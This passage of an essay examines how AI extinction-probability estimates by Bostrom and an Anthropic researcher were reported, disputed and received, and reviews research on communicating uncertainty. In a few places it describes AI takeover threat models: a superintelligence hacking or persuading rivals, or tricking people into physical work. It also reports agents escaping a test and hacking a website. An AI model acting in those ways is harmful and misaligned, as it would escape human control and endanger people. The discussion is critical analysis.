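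Those pauses end exactly when one of the assumed phases does, at 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. The model therefore can't be used to set the length of a pause without knowing how long the period of rapid progress will last, and nobody has measured that. A 50 per cent risk would have fallen only to about 26 per cent after 1.3 years, and launching would still be the best choice under the model.

If people can also speed up development, doing so is often best in the model. Suppose the AI would otherwise arrive in five years and the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent. The best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When safety tests are added, the plan becomes a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date. In the scenario above, tests lengthen the average pause across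 his seven starting risks from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent.

Bostrom warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Development might move to military projects or less scrupulous countries, and a temporary halt might become permanent. He preferred pauses in which the leading developer gives up part of its own lead, because such a pause ends once a competitor catches up. He was warier of a worldwide ban like the one Yudkowsky proposed, since it would need strict enforcement and might never end. He concluded that his analysis alone did not support any particular policy.

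### What happened to the number

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, with a note at the top. There he recommended "not fixating too much on all the specific numbers" and said that other important factors would matter to a final judgement. He added that the analysis including future generations "might never get done". In the copy on his own website, which doesn't have the note, he writes that it becomes "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon raises our life expectancy. In the forum version he writes "plausible" instead.

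People on the forum still objected to the numbers despite the note, though its disclaimers gave Bostrom's defenders something to cite. One commenter wrote that the simple model made a 97 per cent p(doom) acceptable. Bostrom replied that this was highly misleading, because the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it leaves out diminishing value and differences between people. The commenter agreed that the wording had been careless, but repeated the objection using the lower risks that are acceptable under the later models. Someone else attacked the idea that a 96 per cent chance of catastrophe was acceptable, and another reader explained that the figure came only from the simplest model.

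The number spread less outside the forum than one might expect. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared the abstract, which includes the person-affecting assumption and the claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", but gives no figure. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* printed "up to 97% chance of extinction" and explained that the calculation concerned people alive today. Both gave readers the most important condition, probably because Bostrom had put it in the abstract.

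Olle Häggström, the mathematician who imagined the president bombing Germany, wrote in *Full speed ahead!* that in some cases the paper recommends launching immediately even if the risk is 95 per cent. This is accurate, but it applies only if safety work achieves nothing and nobody discounts the future. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the same table entry changes to "never". Later in the essay he dropped the condition and wrote of giving people radical life extension in exchange for a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies. He had read the paper closely and quoted its person-affecting assumption at length, but he didn't mention the note about the numbers.

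The general press made the claim milder. In May, Levy wrote in a WIRED interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, that Bostrom thought "a small chance of AI annihilating all humans might be worth the risk". A small chance is well below 97 per cent, and below even the 18 per cent at which the fullest version of the basic timing model would launch in its mildest case above. The podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI interviewed Bostrom the same month and advertised the episode, *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), with his view that we should keep building "even at the risk of annihilation". In Colorado, the Pagosa Daily Post's *We’re Either Gonna Die Really Soon, or Live Practically Forever* (2026) treated the paper as an optimistic turn and quoted its introduction.

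Kahn's critics quoted his numbers without the conditions, whereas Levy left out Bostrom's number. The omission probably helped Bostrom, because many people would accept a small risk to end disease. But readers who supported him for that reason would be supporting a much weaker claim than the one he had calculated. When a journalist replaces an estimate with vague words, the speaker may be safer, but the public can't judge the estimate.

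Nobody seems to have measured whether the paper reduced trust in Bostrom. He was still giving prominent interviews three months after it came out, but some people who had learned from him reacted badly. Häggström, who ranked Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, called the position he found in the paper abhorrent.

### Objections that remain

Most of the forum's criticism came from people who understood the assumptions and objected to them. One argument started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that p(doom) could stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. If someone offered to kill 97 per cent of people in order to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, the simple model would rate this deal the same as a gamble with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, but hardly anybody would accept it. And if future generations matter even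 slightly, the gamble is worse, since the deal leaves about 246 million survivors who could have children.

Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the consequences are the same. He also pointed out that people fare very unequally under the deal, while everyone shares the same fate under the gamble. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out. If the difference between killing and allowing death matters to how we judge the deal, it should also matter to how we judge a company that launches an AI it knows may kill everyone.

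#### Consent

A patient facing risky surgery decides for himself whether to have it. Häggström complained that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", an omission he called shockingly elitist. He wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched a superintelligence, but he did not require unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban.

The paper's own assumptions show why the vote would be contested. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the annual death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. If the risk of launching starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting ten years cuts it to 7 per cent, while her chance of dying in the meantime is only about 1 per cent. Someone with a few months to live would prefer to launch tomorrow. Bostrom acknowledged that people who love their parents may want an earlier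 launch and people who love their grandchildren a later one, and he thought these concerns might roughly cancel out. But an average over everybody doesn't explain why the 20-year-old should have to accept the risk of an early launch for the sake of people who are dying.

#### Future generations

Bostrom's earlier work gives a different answer. As he notes in this paper, he argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worth it for the sake of future people if they lower existential risk. Critics on the forum therefore thought that choosing the person-affecting view had determined the result before any modelling began.

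One commenter suggested asking how the answer changes if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the selfish optimum in the model that counts only years of life is to launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32 per cent and life expectancy is 774 years. By the same formulas, people willing to make the fairly modest sacrifice of a tenth of those years would wait about 22 years, which halves the risk to 16 per cent.

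Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He saw it as one voice in a "moral parliament", a way of combining several moral theories, and thought it worth working out what each theory implies, which is normal practice in philosophy. Häggström had anticipated this defence and called the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause". He thought Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this calculation now and postponing the other to a future that might never come. The charge of evasion seems unfair, because Bostrom stated the assumption in his abstract and had already published the case for future people. Häggström's complaint about which analysis Bostrom put first is stronger, especially since Bostrom admitted that the companion analysis might never appear.

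#### Other ways to live longer

The paper's argument is strongest if superintelligence is the only way to avoid dying of old age. Bostrom also considers the case where medicine cuts death rates to the post-launch level before anyone releases the AI. If the AI already exists, the recommended pause then rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent, and from 6.3 to 18 years for a starting risk of 80 per cent. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3, the pause at 80 per cent risk is almost 34 years.

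A commenter objected that Bostrom modelled the speed of safety work in great detail but never estimated how likely a large advance in longevity medicine is, so the main tables assume it won't happen. Others wanted him to include cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify waiting longer. He thought cryonics might already work but that hardly anyone signs up for it, and that longevity research had been slow. He gave no probabilities, so a reader who expects large advances in ordinary medicine can only guess how to adjust the recommended delays.

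#### What people want besides years

The models add up quality-adjusted years of life, but most people also want their children to outlive them and humanity to carry on, and some want to live in a world they recognise. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that people may care about future generations, but he didn't model it. He told his critics that voters and governments care much less about the distant future than about people alive now, and pointed to how little they spend on it. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. A survey by Schubert and his colleagues supports the critic, since participants strongly agreed that people should prevent extinction, though they didn't have to give anything up to agree.

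Häggström thought that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 per cent. This is a guess that a survey could test. If he is right, anyone who wants to use Bostrom's calculation to guide policy has to say that most people are confused about their own interests.

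Häggström had written in 2016 that he feared politicians might take Bostrom's calculations about future lives literally, and he now had the same fear about the calculations that leave those lives out. Among their readers, he worried most about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was already pressing ahead with more capable AI. Häggström thought Amodei was intelligent enough to see the flaws in Bostrom's reasoning but strongly motivated to overlook them.

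## Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent and the reaction of September 2026

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). In September 2026 he wrote on the social network X that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. Unlike Yudkowsky and Bostrom, he recommended nothing and didn't weigh the risk against any benefit, so readers drew their own conclusions from the number.

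### Two posts in one evening

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and announced it in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", even if many of them spoke more calmly to the press.

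Hubinger replied 83 minutes later, going by the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). "Jacob is correct here," he began, repeating that "we" really did believe AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the British radio station Gaydio reported. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build smarter versions of themselves, and thought it was happening faster than people had expected.

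Other laboratory staff joined in over the next day. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path at the current pace. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate.

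Hubinger's figure was therefore ordinary in his field, but it was more unusual for someone in his job to publish it under his own name, in reply to a colleague who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives.

### What became of the sentence

Some headlines kept nearly all of the claim. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* went on to give the ten years and the speaker's job, as did PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the ten years, so a reader of the headline can't tell whether the danger is near or a century away. Maxwell's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* changed "more than 10%" to 10%.

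Other coverage left out the number. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), from the Alaskan radio station 650 KENI, replaced both the figure and the decade with "soon". The headline of Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gave neither, and a second Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), turned the estimate into a "non-zero chance", which could also describe a one-in-a-trillion chance.

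The worst distortion was Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which attached Hubinger's probability to Coxon's name and deadline. The change of date matters. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over a decade would mean about 1.05 per cent a year, or 4.4 per cent by the end of 2030. Reaching 10 per cent by then would take an annual risk of 2.4 per cent. Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is the same every year, since he called it low today, but he never gave a figure for 2030. His critics made similar mistakes. The journalist Amanda Shendruk moved his estimate to 2030 in an article about how little such estimates mean, and the engineer Bryan Cantrill credited the figure to Coxon first.

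None of these headlines mentioned that Hubinger thought current models were low-risk, though Maxwell's summary line did. That omitted detail would reassure anyone who feared the chatbot on their phone, but it doesn't reduce the 10 per cent, which was about systems that don't exist yet. The headlines also left out the most alarming thing he wrote, that his company had no plan for controlling those systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was unusual in emphasising the lack of a plan and leaving the number out of the summary. A reader who goes from the headlines to the full post will probably end up more worried.

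The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* unfairly attributes to Anthropic the belief that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, and "I personally" about the 10 per cent figure and the decade. When the figure is attached to the company's name, a personal guess starts to look like an institution's finding.

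The company's published findings about risk concern a different question. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 and judged the risk that their misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers, and an outside organisation also reviewed the report. When he called the risk from present models "low", his view therefore resembled a conclusion that colleagues had documented and checked for earlier models, but he offered no similarly documented and checked analysis for the 10 per cent.

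### In the laboratory and on the aeroplane

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributed the uproar to people inside and outside AI laboratories understanding the same number differently. People in a laboratory can use a p(doom) of 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare it with the risks they accept from planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, where almost nobody would accept one in ten. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

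The comparison is quite fair to Hubinger, because the passenger's own plane is fine and the danger is in the next model. But an aircraft engineer would base a one-in-ten estimate on test flights and failed parts, and listeners assume an AI researcher's figure has a similar basis. A passenger can also decline to board the new plane, whereas nobody could opt out of Hubinger's catastrophe.

The shorthand explanation is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a researcher is so unsure that he thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent. His estimate is the average, 10 per cent. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 820 million, the same as if he were certain the risk was 10 per cent. His uncertainty is a good reason to wait and learn more before building anything, but not a reason to worry less.

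Hubinger's wording also doesn't fit the shorthand reading. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, and people don't usually introduce a thought experiment that way. The public misjudged how much evidence he had, but those who took his statement as a warning understood him correctly.

### What the figure rests on

Hubinger didn't show any working. A figure like his usually combines several judgements, and separating them makes it easier to see where people disagree. For example, someone might think there is a 70 per cent chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50 per cent chance that its makers fail to align it, and a 30 per cent chance that an unaligned one kills everybody.

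0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

These inputs are invented, but his posts are relevant to the first two. He thought self-improvement was coming quickly, and he knew of no adequate plan for alignment. As GDN Online noted, he did not spell out the last step, how AI would wipe people out.

Cantrill, who builds computers for a living and was Hubinger's most technical critic, attacked that step in The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026). He argued that engineering takes more than intelligence because somebody has to act in the physical world, that robots can't yet do what the extinction stories need, and that AI runs on physical systems that people have built and control. Andrew Sharp's *Some of All Fears* (2026) made similar points about particular disasters, arguing that launching nuclear weapons takes several people, biological weapons are very hard to make, and banks keep offline backups.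 The obvious reply is that an AI could get people to do the physical work by paying, persuading or tricking them, and that a system cleverer than its opponents might find a way nobody has listed.

Someone who agrees with Hubinger on the first two steps and with Cantrill on the last might put the last at 3 per cent instead of 30. The total then falls to about 1 per cent, which is still 86 million expected deaths. Disagreeing with Hubinger by a factor of ten therefore does not make the danger unimportant. To conclude that it is unimportant, a critic has to think at least one of the steps is close to impossible.

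Estimates by other people vary even more, partly because they are answers to different questions.

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period, as reported | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Specialists in existential risk, median, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 4.75% |

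The last row comes from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 specialists and experienced forecasters. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, reported that answers in nearly every group ranged from zero to about 75 per cent, and that the highest group median was 4.75 per cent. Hubinger's figure is more than twice as high and covers ten years instead of almost eighty. Much of that gap may be due to AI systems becoming far more capable since 2022, mostly after the tournament's questions were asked.

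Shendruk also printed a list of public figures' estimates, from "more than 0%" for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to more than 95 per cent for Yudkowsky. She defined p(doom) as the probability of extinction and gave Amodei's as 10 to 25 per cent. But Sharp describes Amodei's range as the chance of a catastrophic effect on human civilisation, which some people could survive. If people survive in half of those outcomes, his 25 per cent is a 12.5 per cent chance of extinction, close to Hubinger's figure.

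### Objections to giving a number

Shendruk argued that p(doom) is not a statistic, because nobody has measured anything, there is no agreed method, and extinction, unlike rain or plane crashes, has no record to count. She called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". In her view, averaging many hunches doesn't help, and a large survey of AI researchers itself reported signs that such experts are poor forecasters. When a famous researcher gives a number, she wrote, his reputation stands in for the data.

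She is right that the number is a hunch. A hunch can still be useful, because people must decide what to do about AI before any record exists, and putting numbers on their hunches shows how much they differ. Her argument also counts against confidently dismissing the risk. If there are no grounds for 10 per cent, there are none for 0.001 per cent either, and a government that carries on as before is acting as though the lower figure were right.

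In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold accepted that technical people find such probabilities useful for comparing and revising beliefs among themselves, but he objected to publishing them. He argued that most people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead assume an expert has estimated it, but no established field has a record of predicting such an event. Epidemiologists in the pandemic had earlier outbreaks to study. Hubinger graduated from college in 2019, and Coxon had been doing this work for three years.

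Gold wanted researchers to explain what could go wrong and leave the number out. But his own warning, that AI poses serious risks like any technology this powerful, is vague. Hubinger might have answered the complaint about expertise without dropping the number, by adding a sentence on where it came from. He did write "I personally", but many journalists reported the number without that qualifier.

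Cantrill's main complaint was moral. When he was a first-year student, he and some friends walked into a crowded computer room and announced, as a prank, that a virus was spreading. People pulled out cables and lost their term papers, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they confessed. He concluded that fear spreads faster than any evidence that follows it, so experts, whom the public has to trust, should be the most careful about raising an alarm. He restated the estimate for parents as a greater than one-in-ten chance that a newborn would die because of AI before middle school.

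The translation is correct, and it shows what the figure means better than the headlines do. The story about the prank is less apt, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Hubinger believes what he wrote. If a student sincerely thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a virus, most people would want him to speak up and to say that he wasn't sure, which is roughly what Hubinger did. Cantrill can fairly demand evidence in proportion to the claim, and Hubinger gave none for the last step of the argument.

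Sharp, who writes for a technology newsletter, objected to the record of the people sounding the alarm. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI, Amodei among them, had thought the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and it now looks harmless. Sharp called the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable". Hubinger had given a probability and a date, but Sharp's description can still be right, because Hubinger did not say what would happen in the disaster.

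### Coxon gave no number and no details

Coxon had offered no probability of his own, and journalists criticised him for being vague. Emily Forlini (2026) wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he named no project that could be stopped, proposed no law and produced no internal messages showing that managers had ignored a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public.

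Adding ">10%" to Coxon's thread would not have satisfied Forlini and Lorenz, who wanted evidence of misconduct and something the public could do about it. Their criticism of Coxon as vague, alongside the criticism of Hubinger's number as unscientific, therefore doesn't show that researchers will be criticised whether or not they give a number. Forlini also thought Coxon's lack of detail might have made it easier for other researchers to speak without having to prove anything.

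### Marketing, money and the missing trade-off

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by the posts and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", PinkNews reported. The suspicion is reasonable on its face. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that Axios put at up to $2 trillion, and warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful.

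Most of the evidence suggests that the warnings were not marketing. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Hubinger told investors that his company had no plan for controlling its future products, a statement that few marketing departments would approve, and The Information thought the episode might complicate the share sale.

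Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered the charge by writing that he would burn his equity to the ground "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent higher chance that people survive. By Gowers's arithmetic, that 1 per cent is 82 million expected lives. Zeteo's editors wondered whether he would really do it once the share sale paid out billions. Tetlock's most admired hospital manager also chose life over money without hesitating, but Tetlock's readers saw the manager pay for the operation, whereas nobody could take up Thomas's offer.

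Hubinger's post did not mention a trade-off, but readers supplied one. Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why people at the laboratories were building something they thought could destroy the world. If the answer is money, then Anthropic is trading everyone's lives for profit, a highly taboo trade-off. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, headed his reply with the accusation that Anthropic had just threatened to kill billions of people. The posts he quoted contain no such threat, and he would hardly have read one into the same estimate from a university.

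The experiments on trust suggested that it makes more sense to distrust people who impose a risk than people who only estimate it. Hubinger is in both positions, since he studies how to prevent the danger and works for a company that is creating it.

Thompson's question has an answer that doesn't involve greed. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explained that many AI researchers expect the first true superintelligence to stop all its rivals by hacking them, persuading them or attacking their data centres. Anyone who believes this, and thinks he can build a safe one, has a strong reason to build it first. For such a person, the 10 per cent matters less than how much his own company changes it. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent with Anthropic in the race. If it would be 12 per cent without Anthropic, because less careful companies would lead, then Anthropic's participation prevents 164 million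 expected deaths. If it would be 9 per cent without Anthropic, because Anthropic makes everyone hurry, then its participation causes 82 million expected deaths.

Hubinger's number is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether he ought to stay. Coxon seems to have agreed with him about the danger but not about this difference. He urged researchers to ask whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

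### What changed afterwards

Forlini wrote that Coxon's resignation post had more than 150 million views within two days and had even reached her group chat of reporters who don't cover technology. The singer Sheryl Crow told her followers to take Coxon seriously. Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views when Zeteo copied it. These view counts don't show how many people saw the posts or who was persuaded.

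Zeteo's copies of the posts allow a crude comparison, because four people then working at the laboratories posted on the same subject within a day and only one gave a probability of extinction. On X, a post with many replies per like has often annoyed people.

| Who | What the post contained | Views | Replies per 100 likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade | 40.2 million | 8.2 |
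| Thomas, Anthropic | His shares for a 1% better chance | 1.01 million | 6.1 |
| Wolfe, OpenAI | No known probability | 506,000 | 5.5 |
| Wang, Anthropic | No figure | 2.01 million | 3.8 |

Hubinger drew the most replies per like, but Wolfe, who declined to give a number, wasn't far behind. Replies can be friendly, and Hubinger's ratio may also reflect his post's far larger audience of strangers or his position as the most senior of the four in safety work. At most, the number may have made a bad reception somewhat worse.

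Politicians reacted quickly, with different proposals. Thompson counted dozens in the United States and abroad who called for new safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing the following week on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger in a letter to the Labour politician Andy Burnham asking for a multinational treaty. The letter is the clearest case of someone finding the figure useful, because a named expert's estimate is easier to cite than a general worry.

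The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed Coxon's warning as "fear of data centers, fear of change" in "one well-written tweet". Claims Journal covered his rejection in *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Michael also said that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) traced that move to a dispute that predated the posts. Amodei had refused to let the military use his models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the two sides were already in court.

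The posts' effect on public opinion is harder to tell. Axios noted that Americans had long been souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Forlini thought people were especially ready to listen because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test and hacked the website Hugging Face. A poll that found more fear in late September than in August would therefore reflect at least the hack, Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's number.

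Hubinger seems to have kept his job. Gold and Shendruk still described him as the head of alignment science a week after the post, and there is no public sign that Anthropic disciplined him or changed the rules on what its staff may say. General Motors once discouraged employees from writing the word "safety", while several Anthropic employees posted publicly about their fears of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, didn't try to calm people down either. On 12 September he published an essay on pacing the development of AI, in which he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company filed its prospectus in October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), so the post hadn't stopped the share sale.

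## What research says about numbers, vague words and scientists' caution

Jake Gold's advice to leave probabilities out of warnings about AI makes sense if people trust a vague warning more than a percentage. Psychologists have tested a similar idea, mostly with official statistics and climate forecasts, and in most of their experiments, uncertainty expressed in words reduced trust more than uncertainty expressed in numbers.

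### Ranges and disclaimers

Some of the best evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Everyone saw a figure, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on seven-point scales.

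| What people read | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a disclaimer in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant. The disclaimer lowered trust in the figure by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. Across all four online experiments, the disclaimer lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and the range lowered it by 0.15. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The disclaimer lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly changed it.

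In the later experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range made little difference. One news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and even that wide range did not significantly reduce trust. But trust in the figure fell when the article gave the range without the central estimate, or wrote the range as ±99,000. Readers who disliked immigration trusted migration statistics less than other readers did, but the range affected both groups in the same way. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those whose version gave the rate as a range, from 3.7 to 4.1 per cent, noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the other readers did.

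Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did no harm, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. Herman Kahn defended his casualty figures by pointing to words like "about" and "may". If his readers reacted the same way, those words may not have helped him, even when people quoted them.

Two features of these experiments limit what an AI researcher can learn from them. They concerned measured quantities, and nobody has measured the risk of extinction. The people who read the disclaimer had also seen an exact figure, so the experiments compared two ways of hedging a number. No participant read a purely vague statement such as "AI poses serious risks", which contains no figure to doubt.

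A study of COVID-19 forecasts is closer to the AI case, and its result is less encouraging. According to *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people who saw predicted deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. The COVID-19 researchers concluded that a range may be more honest but erodes public confidence. A wide range for a future death toll may worry people in a way that a wide range for last quarter's unemployment doesn't.

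*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It sorts uncertainty into four types: gaps in knowledge, error ranges and probabilities, disagreement among experts or studies, and the general possibility that science will change its mind. Showing disagreement did most of the harm to credibility and belief, and never had a positive effect. Gustafson and Rice found that error ranges and probabilities had only positive effects or none, which is slightly too generous, because the ±99,000 version did lower trust in the figure.

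This distinction is useful for p(doom). A single researcher who gives 10 per cent states a probability, the kind of uncertainty that did little damage. A journalist who lists a dozen researchers' estimates, from nearly zero to more than 95 per cent, shows readers that the experts disagree. If the review's pattern holds for AI, such lists should hurt the field's credibility more than any one estimate does. The disagreement is real, so researchers can't honestly solve the problem by hiding it.

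### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives ordinary words fixed probability ranges. "Very likely" means more than 90 per cent, "likely" more than 66, "unlikely" less than 33 and "very unlikely" less than 10. David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, understood these words in sentences from the panel's reports. They randomly assigned people to see either the published sentences with the panel's table of meanings, or the same sentences with the numbers included, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

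In every country studied, people read the panel's words for probability as much closer to 50 per cent than its scientists had intended, according to a summary for an IPCC (2016) meeting on communication. Putting the number in the sentence brought readings closer to the intended ones. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reported that 27 per cent of some 10,000 people interpreted the words as the panel meant them, and that the share rose to only 40 per cent with numbers. The panel's definitions are partly to blame for the misreadings, because its categories overlap. "Likely" includes everything up to 100 per cent, though many readers would suppose that it stops where "very likely" begins.

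On the official scale used by American intelligence agencies, "very unlikely" covers probabilities of 5 to 20 per cent. A headline could therefore accurately report a 10 per cent estimate as "AI is very unlikely to kill everyone", which few people would read as a warning.

Word choice also affects how solid the science seems. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought there was less scientific agreement behind an outcome when they read that it was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". The two phrases can describe the same odds, but "unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that the outcome won't happen. A researcher who wants people to take a 5 per cent risk seriously would therefore do better to say it has a small probability,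 and better still to add the figure.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

No published experiment seems to have changed only the stated probability of extinction and measured how much people trust the person who gave it. The closest is an informal poll by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. Their first estimates had a median of 11 per cent and an average of 24 per cent.

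The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates, although AI safety advocates use it more than any other in public. It described experts as giving extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", and a reader suggested that people who had just answered 11 per cent may have moved down towards that figure. Viscusi's mock jurors seemed to use a company's value of life in much the same way. If the reader is right, the effect of a stated probability depends on what people believed beforehand, and a figure meant to alarm them can reassure those who had assumed a higher one.

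The poll is weak evidence, however. Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round, and people found a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music, about as compelling as the real ones. The readers' starting estimates may not mean much either. In a survey connected with the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, college graduates gave a median of 2 per cent for extinction by AI before 2100. The institute then asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Across the world's population, the first answer implies 164 million expected deaths and the second about 270. People whose answers change this much with the wording of the question probably have no settled estimate for an expert's number to contradict.

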